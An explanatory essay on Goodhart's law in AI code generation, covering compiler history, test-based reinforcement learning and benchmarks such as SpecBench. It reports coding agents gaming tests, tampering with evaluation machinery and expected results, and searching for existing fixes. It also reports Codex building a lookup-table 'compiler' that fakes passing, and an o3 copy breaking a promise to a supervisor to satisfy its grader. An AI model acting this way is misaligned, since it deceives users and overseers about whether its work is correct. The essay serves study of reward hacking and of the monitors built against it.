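# Goodhart's Law and the Automation of Software Development by AI

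## From compilers to coding agents

AI code generation uses language models, AI systems that learn from very large collections of text, to write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. By late 2026 these systems write a large share of new software. Companies rely largely on measurements to train them, compare them and decide whether to accept their work, usually by checking whether a program passes a set of tests. Goodhart's law, an observation from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimise for it. It applies to generated code because a program can pass every test and still not do what its users wanted.

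People have wanted machines to write programs for about as long as computers have existed. A processor carries out only machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for tiny operations, such as adding two values or copying one from memory. Writing those numbers by hand is slow and error-prone. Much of the history of programming languages consists of finding more convenient ways to write programs and having a machine translate them into those numbers.

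### Automatic programming before language models

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) traced the phrase "automatic programming" to a paper that Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army site. At the time, programmers punched code into paper tape and read it by looking at the holes. Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible, by which he meant that a programmer could write a short code such as CLA and the machine would punch the right holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler and no longer think of it as automatic programming.

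By the early 1950s the phrase covered more ambitious systems, many of them simulating a machine that was easier to program than the real one. Most programmers did not take them seriously. John Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, the first widely used language to resemble algebra. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that the early systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. He also blamed promoters who credited their systems with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". The systems actually did clerical work, and did it inefficiently, with many exceptions for programmers to remember.

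Money was the main argument for trying again. Programmers cost a computing centre at least as much as the machine did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. IBM (1954) promised in its preliminary report that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The programmer would write formulas, and a program now called a compiler would translate them into machine code. Backus thought the project would be in serious danger if the translated programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so his team put most of its effort into speed.

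*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one job in which a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave a wrong answer. The programmer studied the output, found the mistake in one of his statements, corrected it and recompiled, and the program was then correct. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. He still had to debug with Fortran, but he could do it in the Fortran text without looking at the machine instructions.

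Parnas concluded from this history that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time, meaning one further from machine code. On this account, automation changed what programmers wrote but never removed the programmer, and people stopped calling the result automatic once they were used to it.

Program synthesis was an attempt to escape the pattern. The user would state in mathematical terms what result a program must give, and the machine would search for a program that gives it, or derive one by proof. To specify sorting, one can require that the output list y₁, …, yₙ contains exactly the items of the input list, each as often as before, and that yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1. Neither condition describes how to sort. But even this specification is easy to get wrong, because if the condition about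 the items is left out, a program that returns n copies of zero satisfies it. Parnas had noticed that people make mistakes in such specifications just as they do in algorithms. He also expected the resulting programs to be very inefficient, and he pointed out that when a specification does describe an algorithm, writing it is simply programming.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks (1986), who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, offered an explanation of why new tools kept yielding less than people hoped. He divided the work of making software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are working out the program's concepts, including what data it holds, how the pieces relate and what it must do in each case. The accidental tasks are expressing these concepts in a programming language and fitting the program to a machine. High-level languages had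 removed accidental work and, by most observers' estimates, made programmers at least five times as productive, but such gains could not keep repeating. If accidental work is a fraction a of the whole, a tool that eliminates it speeds up the whole by 1/(1 − a), so a tenfold gain requires accidental work to be nine-tenths of the total. Brooks believed that the conceptual work already took most of the time.

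Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding "precisely what to build". He argued that clients do not know what they want in enough detail, and cannot know until they have tried some version of the product. He accepted that a few kinds of program could be generated directly from a statement of the problem, as some systems already did for sorting and for solving differential equations. In these fields a few parameters describe each problem, many methods of solution exist, and explicit rules determine which method to choose. He could not see how to extend this to ordinary software, which rarely has these properties.

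Language models entered programming through code completion, a long-standing feature of editing programs that lists the names that would fit after the programmer types a few letters. A language model predicts how a text continues. In public code, a function often follows a comment that describes it, so a model trained on such code can write the function from the comment. Around 2021, products such as GitHub Copilot began to suggest whole functions in this way. Chat assistants then accepted requests in plain prose. They were followed by coding agents, language models that can read files, run commands, edit code and repeat these steps until the model judges a task done. In February 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing what one wants and adjusting the requests based on the results, while reading little or none of the code.

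### Translation without fixed rules

Calling English the next higher-level language in Parnas's series describes what the programmer does all day fairly well, but the comparison fails at the translation step.

A compiler translates a language in which each valid statement has a defined meaning. IBM's 1954 report set the order of operations, so that a + b/c means a plus the quotient of b and c, not the sum divided by c. Within such rules, the compiler can choose only the method. In one example from Backus and colleagues, a formula for the root of an equation mentions B/2 twice and squares it once. The compiler computed B/2 once and squared it by multiplication, which was quicker than calling the general routine for powers, without changing the formula's meaning. The programmer got back any statement that broke the rules of the language, with a remark on the type of error. When a compiler has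 a bug, it departs from a written definition, so somebody can identify the fault and repair it for every user at once. This is why the programmer with the 47 statements could look for his mistake in his own Fortran, and why hardly anyone today reads the machine code that a compiler produces.

A language model has no such definition to work from. It produces a program piece by piece, according to probabilities learned in training, and the same request can yield different programs. Developers then adjust those probabilities by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well, often by passing tests. This process does not guarantee that the program does what the request meant. The model may misinterpret a clear request. More often, the request has no exact meaning to preserve because it leaves most of the program undecided.

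To carry out the request "sort customers by name", somebody has to decide whether "name" means first name or surname, and where the surname begins in "Gabriel García Márquez" if the database stores the full name in one field. The simplest comparison in many programming languages uses character codes, which put every capital letter before every small one, so "de Souza" lands after "Zhang". Swedish alphabetical order places Ö after Z, while German dictionaries treat it like O. Two customers named John Smith also need an order, perhaps by customer number or by their previous positions in the list. Some records may have no name. The program can rearrange the stored list, which will break any other part of the system that relied on the old order, or return a sorted copy. Almost any method is fast enough for a few hundred customers, but a list of a few billion may not fit in memory.

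A human programmer would ask about one or two of these points and settle the others from habit or knowledge of the business. A language model settles them too, usually without listing them. Its choices tend to follow common practice in the code it was trained on, which is often what the customer wanted. In Brooks's terms, these are small essential decisions, which compilers and other earlier tools left entirely to the programmer. Because a model makes them, it is far more useful than a compiler to someone who cannot program, but somebody also has to check the resulting code.

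Programs can be checked against a specification or a test suite. A specification is a statement of what a program should do, and it can be anything from a four-word request to a long document or a set of formulas. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. A test of the customer program might use the input Cole, Adams and Baker, with Adams, Baker, Cole as the expected output. A program that puts "de Souza" after "Zhang" would pass this test. If the customer wanted ordinary alphabetical order, this would be a false pass, because the program is wrong but passes the tests. A false rejection is the opposite error, in which a correct program fails the tests. For example, a test might require the two John Smiths to be in order of customer number, although the request permits either order. A program that leaves them in their old order would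 then fail despite being correct.

A test suite is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted. Mathematical proof is far stricter than testing but has the same problem, since, as Brooks observed, even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. In a shared project, people also check the work. A programmer or an agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the code base, accepts it or sends it back. Researchers compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For coding tasks the scoring rule is usually also a test suite, so tests are often used to train a model, to steer it during a task and to rank it against other models.

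### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. In one of her examples, the more everyone expects high exam marks, the less the marks distinguish one student from another.

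Both sentences describe an outcome but don't explain what causes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce it. In the paper's notation, G is the true goal and M is the measure. The "regulator", whoever sets the target, cannot observe G, so it keeps only the cases in which M reaches a threshold c, and it can apply more pressure by raising c.

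Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant and occurs with any imperfect measure. Suppose M = G + noise. Selecting for a high M then selects partly for a high G and partly for luck. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances s² and t², the expected value of G at a score of m is m × s²/(s² + t²). With equal variances, half of a high score is luck on average. The same thing happens when a software team asks a model for a hundred versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most tests. That version is probably better than average, but its score overstates its quality, because some of its faults happen to be ones the tests miss. Selection still helps, and one can correct for the luck by discounting high scores. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act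 on, treats this variant as the easiest to overcome.

In extremal Goodhart, optimising a measure leads to conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Code length can fail in a similar way. Among the functions programmers ordinarily write, shorter ones tend to be easier to understand, but a tool that minimises length without limit will produce dense one-line functions that nobody can read, even though every function in the original sample fit the rule. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can come suddenly as optimisation grows stronger.

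Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a measure that does not cause the goal. Test coverage, for example, is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Careful teams tend to have high coverage and few bugs, both because of their care. A manager who sees the correlation might have a tool generate tests that run every line but check none of the results. Coverage would rise to 100%, but the program would be no more reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades in the register, after which the pupils have learned nothing more and the grades no longer reflect what they know.

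The adversarial variant of Goodhart's Law requires a second party whose goal differs from the regulator's. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a company that pays programmers for each bug they fix gives them a reason to plant bugs. With coding agents, the second party is a model. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, whether or not one describes the model as having a goal. In 2022 this was still largely a worry about the future. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a model optimises against an imperfect scoring model. It did not expect to observe adversarial effects because the models in its experiments were too weak to produce them, and it cautioned that its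 results might not hold for more capable systems.

Optimising a proxy does not always end badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large mismatches are. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. For code, a long tail would mean that some programs score perfectly and are badly wrong. A program that prints "Adams, Baker, Cole" whatever the input, for example, passes the earlier test with those three names. If the test instead used a hundred thousand random lists and checked each output against the two conditions for sorting given earlier, it would be hard to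 write a program that passes and does not sort, though one that passes could still handle "de Souza" in a way the customer dislikes. The harm that optimisation can do therefore depends a good deal on how thorough the check is, which varies enormously from one programming task to another.

### How much code AI writes in late 2026

Developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting shared code, propose changes through pull requests. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026) gives the same numbers in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* and attributes them to GitHub's annual Octoverse report. The number of agent-drafted requests grew about sixfold in those six months while their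 share grew about two and a half times, so the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled. The figures do not show how many of the agent-drafted requests maintainers accepted.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approved the generated code. Such percentages measure the volume of AI-generated code but give little information about its usefulness, which is a reason for caution when a company makes one a target.

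Surveys cover more of the industry but depend on what developers report. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 90% of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47% of code. Sonar's question also counted code that AI had only helped with, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. As EconoTimes noted in October 2026, no one has measured the share for the software industry as a whole.

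## How models are trained to write code that passes tests

A language model trained to predict public code learns what programs usually look like, including their bugs. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write programs that work, or at least programs that a checker accepts.

This later stage has become very large. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the number of environments at about a million. Each environment is a task packaged with whatever the model needs to attempt it. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than the initial training on text. One recent model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. At one minute per attempt, a person would need about 190 years of continuous work to judge them all. A программ therefore has to assign the rewards, and for code it usually does so by running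 tests.

### From a pull request to a training task

The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, described its method in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026). The team starts with accepted GitHub pull requests that link to a description of the problem. An automated pipeline separates each fix from its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and packages it with the software it needs to run.

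The pipeline also produces a script that runs the tests and returns a single result, pass or fail. The script must return fail when the pipeline adds only the tests to the broken project, and pass when it adds both the tests and the fix. If the script gets either case wrong, an AI agent repairs it and the pipeline tries again.

Suppose the customer-sorting program from the previous section crashed whenever a record had no name. The maintainers fixed it by putting nameless records at the end of the list, and they added a test for this. The pipeline removes the fix and gives the model the broken program with a description of the crash. The script then tests the model's attempt. After many attempts, training makes the model more likely to repeat steps that led to a pass and less likely to repeat steps that led to a failure.

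The two conditions weed out scripts that always pass or always fail. But they require running the tests on only two versions of the program, one known to be broken and one known to be right, while the model will produce thousands of others. One attempt might put the nameless records first, which is consistent with the description, and still fail the maintainers' test. Another might delete those customer records and pass, if the test checks only that the program no longer crashes.

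### What a wrong verdict teaches

If the tests reject the program that puts nameless records first, that is a false rejection. Training then makes a legitimate solution less likely, and over many such cases the model may learn to guess what a test's author had in mind instead of following the request. If the tests accept the program that deletes records, that is a false pass, and training makes deletion more likely. A mistaken pass or rejection produces the same reward as a correct one, so the model learns from it just as readily.

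How many of the rewarded programs are correct depends on the tests and also on how often the model succeeds. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, and let f be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Assume, for simplicity, that correct programs always pass. Then a share p of all attempts is correct and passes, a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes, and the chance that a passing program is correct is

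p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f = 0.1, the tests catch nine out of ten wrong programs. On a task that the model gets right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), 1,000 attempts produce 600 correct programs and 40 false passes, so 94% of the passing programs are correct. On a hard task with p = 0.05, they produce 50 correct programs and 95 false passes, so only 34% of the passing programs are correct, even though the tests catch the same share of wrong programs. Medical screening for rare diseases has the same problem, since most positive results can come from healthy people.

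This is awkward for developers, because they most want the model to improve on hard tasks. To reach 94% on the hard task, the tests could let through only about one in every 285 wrong programs.

### Why training makes the tests weaker

The value of f depends on both the tests and which wrong programs the model writes, so it changes as training changes what the model writes.

On the hard task, 1,000 attempts gave 50 correct programs, 95 false passes and 855 failures. Suppose training makes every kind of passing program ten times as common relative to the failures. The proportions become 500 to 950 to 855. Correct programs rise from 5% of attempts to 22%, so training has helped, even with these tests. But false passes rise from 9.5% to 41%, and f rises from 0.1 to 0.53. If training continues until every attempt passes, f reaches 1, because the only wrong programs left are ones the tests accept.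 A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it rise from 14.5% to 100%, although only about a third of the programs are then correct.

On the easier task, f also ends at 1, but 94% of the final programs are correct. A high f does little harm if the model rarely writes wrong programs.

This calculation assumes that training favours correct programs and false passes equally, which may be too optimistic. A single trick can work on many tasks, unlike a correct solution, and may also be easier to find. If so, it would spread faster than correct solutions. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment with four small games, each with a loophole in its rules or scoring. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, the problem begins as regressional Goodhart, with some wrong programs passing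 by luck, and moves towards adversarial Goodhart as the model learns which wrong programs pass.

### Removing badly posed tasks

Some wrong verdicts come from faulty tasks and can be avoided before training starts. The Qwen team found task descriptions that were only a few words with no context, and others that referred to private Slack conversations. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the description. Others required the output to contain the original programmer's spelling mistakes, so a program with the correct spelling would fail.

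The team built a filter to find such tasks. An AI agent explores the project, reads the tests and judges whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the description asks for. The team compared these judgements with human ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Across its configurations, the agent scored 91 to 95 out of 100 on clarity, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests match the description. It did best on the second question when it could also see the original fix. That question is harder because the agent has to work out from the source code what the tests exercise.

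The filter found that bad tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks the model never solved than of the tasks it solved often. Many of the unsolved tasks are broken, though a developer could easily mistake them for the most valuable part of the collection. By the earlier formula, the rare passes on such tasks would deserve little trust anyway.

Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real GitHub problems, but made little difference on a third, SWE-bench Verified.

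### Shortcuts and the monitor

With better tasks, a model can still pass in ways nobody intended. The checker tests only the finished code, so it cannot distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it found somewhere. As precautions, the Qwen team first removed later changes from each project's history, which could reveal the answer, and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then had an automated reviewer examine the attempts of one model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall.

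| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of these attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the change to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

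For most of these behaviours, attempts that included them passed less often than average. The team took this as a sign that its precautions had reduced the benefit of the shortcuts. That may be right, but a model might also turn to shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, in which case its pass rate would be low even if the shortcuts helped. The clearest exception is retrieving an existing solution, which was rare but succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the average attempt. Reinforcement learning tends to make whatever succeeds more common.

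The team's remedy was a monitor that logs the agent's commands, network use and edits throughout each attempt and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. When an attempt matches a serious pattern, the monitor reduces the reward, even if the code passes the tests. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of recent attempts, prioritizing those that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any new recurring trick to the list.

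The team compared Qwen-Turbo trained with and without this monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. Without the monitor, an average of 28.57% of attempts passed the tests while using a monitored shortcut, and 40.22% passed cleanly. With it, those averages were 0.56% and 60.53%. The model trained without the monitor therefore had the higher total pass rate, 68.8% compared with 61.1%, even though it had about a third fewer clean passes.

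The rise in clean solutions suggests that the model could have solved many of these tasks honestly but had learned not to. The unmonitored run also suggests this, because its pass rate could keep rising while its clean rate dropped sharply towards the end of training.

The monitor also determines which solutions count as "clean", which weakens these figures. Any shortcut missing from its list counts as clean, so a model that had learned to switch from the listed shortcuts to others would produce the same improvement. The regular reviews of passing attempts for new tricks make this less likely. A clean pass can still be an ordinary false pass, such as the program that deletes nameless customers.

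### Three demands on a checker

The Qwen team says a checker should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable checker is efficient enough to judge every attempt in training. A faithful checker's verdicts reflect what the user wanted, not just a narrow part of it. A robust checker stays accurate on unusual programs and as a model learns to satisfy it.

The team argues that most existing checkers have only two of these. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but far too slow. A language model acting as judge is cheap to run and can consider qualities that tests miss, but a model in training can learn to exploit it. Test suites are also cheap to run and, in the team's view, relatively robust, but they cover only a small part of what people want. But in the team's own results on SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without the monitor triggered it in 51% of attempts. A test that compares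 two numbers may be hard to fool, but a model can instead exploit the files and records around the test.

Web pages show the trade-off well, because a page can run without errors and still look awful or have a button that does nothing. The team tried judges that read the code and looked at screenshots, but models trained on their scores wrote longer and longer code, which raised the scores. The team then built a judge that plans clicks and other actions, carries them out in a real browser and scores what happens. Padding the code does little to raise a score based on how the page behaves. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length, and the pages scored higher on tasks outside the training set.

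Users are the most reliable judges of code because they know what they wanted, or at least notice when they haven't got it. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of work between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the initial requests, 3.5% of replies were approvals, 20.0% were rejections and 76.6% were neither. When a program works, people rarely say so and usually just ask for the next thing. Faults in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of the rejections, and misunderstandings for 21.1%. Training on this feedback raised a model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. But the engineers could react only to what they noticed, so the records don't capture faults that surface months later.

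### Whether a fixed reward can last

The team concludes from this work that no fixed reward function can remain effective as models grow more capable, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checkers. The unmonitored run is good evidence that one reward stopped working, but the general claim is harder to establish. The monitoring experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the updating.

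The team calls reward hacking "inevitable" and cites Joar Skalse and colleagues, who formally defined the term in 2022. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They proved that when a model can choose among all possible strategies, including random mixtures of them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every strategy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless as a guide. Almost any omission therefore makes a proxy hackable. However, this means only that a harmful change exists among the possible strategies, and training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues also showed that useful unhackable proxies exist for limited sets of strategies.

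In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a model from economics in which employees neglect the parts of a job that their bosses cannot measure. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its work, but the evaluation covers only K of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. For a quality whose true importance is w, the agent acts as if its importance were λr + (1 − λ)w when the evaluation covers it with weight r, and only (1 − λ)w when it does not. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the qualities outside the evaluation than the best possible division would.

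The theorem guarantees some waste under any incomplete evaluation, but the waste can be small, and the work can keep improving as agents become more capable. Suppose passing tests and being easy to maintain matter equally, each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation counts only the tests. The ideal is to split the effort equally. With λ = 0.5 and r = w, the agent instead puts 80% into passing tests and 20% into maintainability, which lowers the total value of the work by about 5%. A more capable agent with three times as much effort to spend would divide it in the same proportions, but would still put more into maintainability than the ideal split of the original effort.

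Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow when agents use more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 20 tools give 210, so doubling the tools would require nearly four times as much evaluation. This count includes every quality regardless of how much it matters, and a developer could reasonably ignore many of them.

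The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, as support. The theorem implies that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program does what it should. But a checker does not have to decide every case. It can require a mathematical proof that each program meets its specification and reject any program without a valid one. Such a checker would reject some correct programs, but it would never accept one that violates the specification, however capable the model became.

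The claim therefore seems right for tests of ordinary software, where the specification leaves out much of what people want, but too strong as a general law. A fixed checker can stay accurate if it covers everything that matters about a task. Even an accurate checker will eventually stop being useful for training, because once every attempt passes, the reward no longer distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. The developer then needs harder tasks.

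### Models that aim at the grader

So far the danger has been that a model learns particular tricks. It might instead learn to work out what the grader (the process that scores its output) rewards, and produce that. On most training tasks this would look exactly like helpfulness, because the grader usually rewards what the developer intended. Tests cannot show whether a model is trying to help or trying to score well when both motives lead to the same code.

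*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the model's grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers call the model reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of their graders' stated preferences. They used training rather than simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and act accordingly.

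They applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's rate before it read any documents was close to 87%, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty caused most of the gap between 87% and 9%. The lower rate is not very reassuring if the model kept its promise because it believed honesty would score well.

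The researchers also tested morally neutral preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies of o3 sided more with the grader on average, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the copies' behaviour changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later copies had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

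The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. One small replication on a different model does not overturn the finding about o3, but it counts against the idea that any amount of such training produces reward-seeking.

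The variety of the training may explain the difference. The essay *Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of why. In each environment, an agent can succeed through a local skill, such as knowing how a certain library behaves, or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. Practice in one environment may improve both approaches in others. If reasoning about the grader gives better results on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do, then adding environments favours it. In simulations, this way of reasoning could start out very rare and still become dominant if the training was diverse enough.

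Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The intuition is that if a developer spreads a million attempts over a thousand environments instead of ten, the model gets a hundredth as much practice at the peculiarities of each, but it can still practise a habit that is useful everywhere in all million attempts.

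The standard fix for a bad proxy is to add training tasks on which the proxy and the real goal call for different behavior. This works against a narrow trick, such as returning the answers to one set of tests. But Højmark and colleagues point out that it may fail against reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences will score well on the new tasks too.

Varied training should also favour good habits, such as reading the request carefully and checking one's own work, because they are useful in every environment. Whether it favours reasoning about the grader even more depends on how much extra reward that reasoning brings, which depends on how often the graders are wrong. The model in *Physics of RL* leaves much of this out. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about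 its grader. *Physics of RL* calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes testing the prediction about variety on small language models, where researchers could set the advantage of reward-seeking themselves and then vary the number of environments.

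## What agents build when tests are the only feedback

Optimisation against tests continues after training, on every job an agent does. A coding agent may revise a program for hours, and it tends to keep edits that make more tests pass. A programmer can still read a small bug fix, but an agent that builds a database or a compiler from scratch may produce tens of thousands of lines, and the people who asked for the program then rely mostly on the tests.

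### Features that work alone and fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such tests can mislead. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete program from a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The reference programs range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The researchers then run held-out tests, which the agent never sees. These average 93 per task and combine the features as a user would. The specification already requires the combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

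The result of interest is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = (visible pass rate) − (held-out pass rate).

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL. Suppose one table lists employees with their department numbers, and another gives each department's name. To find the names of departments with more than 50 employees, a query uses JOIN to match rows from the two tables, GROUP BY to group them by department name, HAVING to keep the groups with more than 50 rows, and SELECT to pick the name column. Agents often wrote separate code for each keyword. Their code for GROUP BY worked on an ordinary table, which was all the visible tests required, but it could not find a column that came from a join. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. To pass more of them, its parts would have needed a shared record of which columns exist at each stage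 of a query.

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, using models available in early 2026. Visible scores were close to perfect for every agent, while held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

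Bigger programs may have bigger gaps partly because the benchmark gives them fewer visible tests for their size. Small tasks have 53 visible tests on average and large ones have 54, which is one test per 100 lines of reference code in the small tasks and one per 840 in the large.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, tended to have smaller gaps, though no model's gap reached zero. Claude Code fits this trend poorly, because its gaps in the comparison of search methods were 43 to 48 points even though it ran Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time.

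Those methods decide which version of a program the agent works on next. Linear refines a single version repeatedly and returns the last one. Autoresearch does the same but keeps whichever version had the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions and branches from the most promising. Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench, develops AIDE, and three of the four SpecBench researchers also worked on the paper that introduced AIDE. In the SpecBench results, AIDE gave Codex its best held-out scores but gave OpenCode its largest gap, and it made little difference to Claude Code.

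Longer search did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the gap in the worst tenth of runs often grew. An agent that already passes nearly all the visible tests can spend its remaining steps patching individual features, which does little to improve the underlying design.

### A compiler that compiled nothing

The most extreme program came from the task of building a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing C compiler on the same machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a short fingerprint of the source code it receives, looks it up in the table, and emits instructions that print the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

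Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded this useful program and chose the table because it compared only visible scores. The table is an example of the long tail in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, since it has an almost perfect score but is badly wrong. A search for high scores is likely to find such programs.

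Readers also need the held-out score to interpret the gap. On the C compiler task, AIDE's runs had a median gap of 55 points, but some had a gap of zero because their programs did not work at all.

### Whether a gap means cheating

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking. That is correct by definition if the term covers any program that scores well on a proxy without doing the intended task, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. But "hacking" suggests cheating, and they do not accuse the SQL agents of that. They attribute the database's disconnected parts to the agents' habit of working on one check at a time. The distinction matters in practice because better protection of the tests can stop an agent from passing them with a lookup table, but it will not make an agent better at designing a database.

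An honest programmer would produce a gap too. A query with SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING involves six pairs of features. If each pair works together with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole query works with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Single-feature tests exercise none of these pairs, so the programmer can score 100% on them and still have a gap of 47 points.

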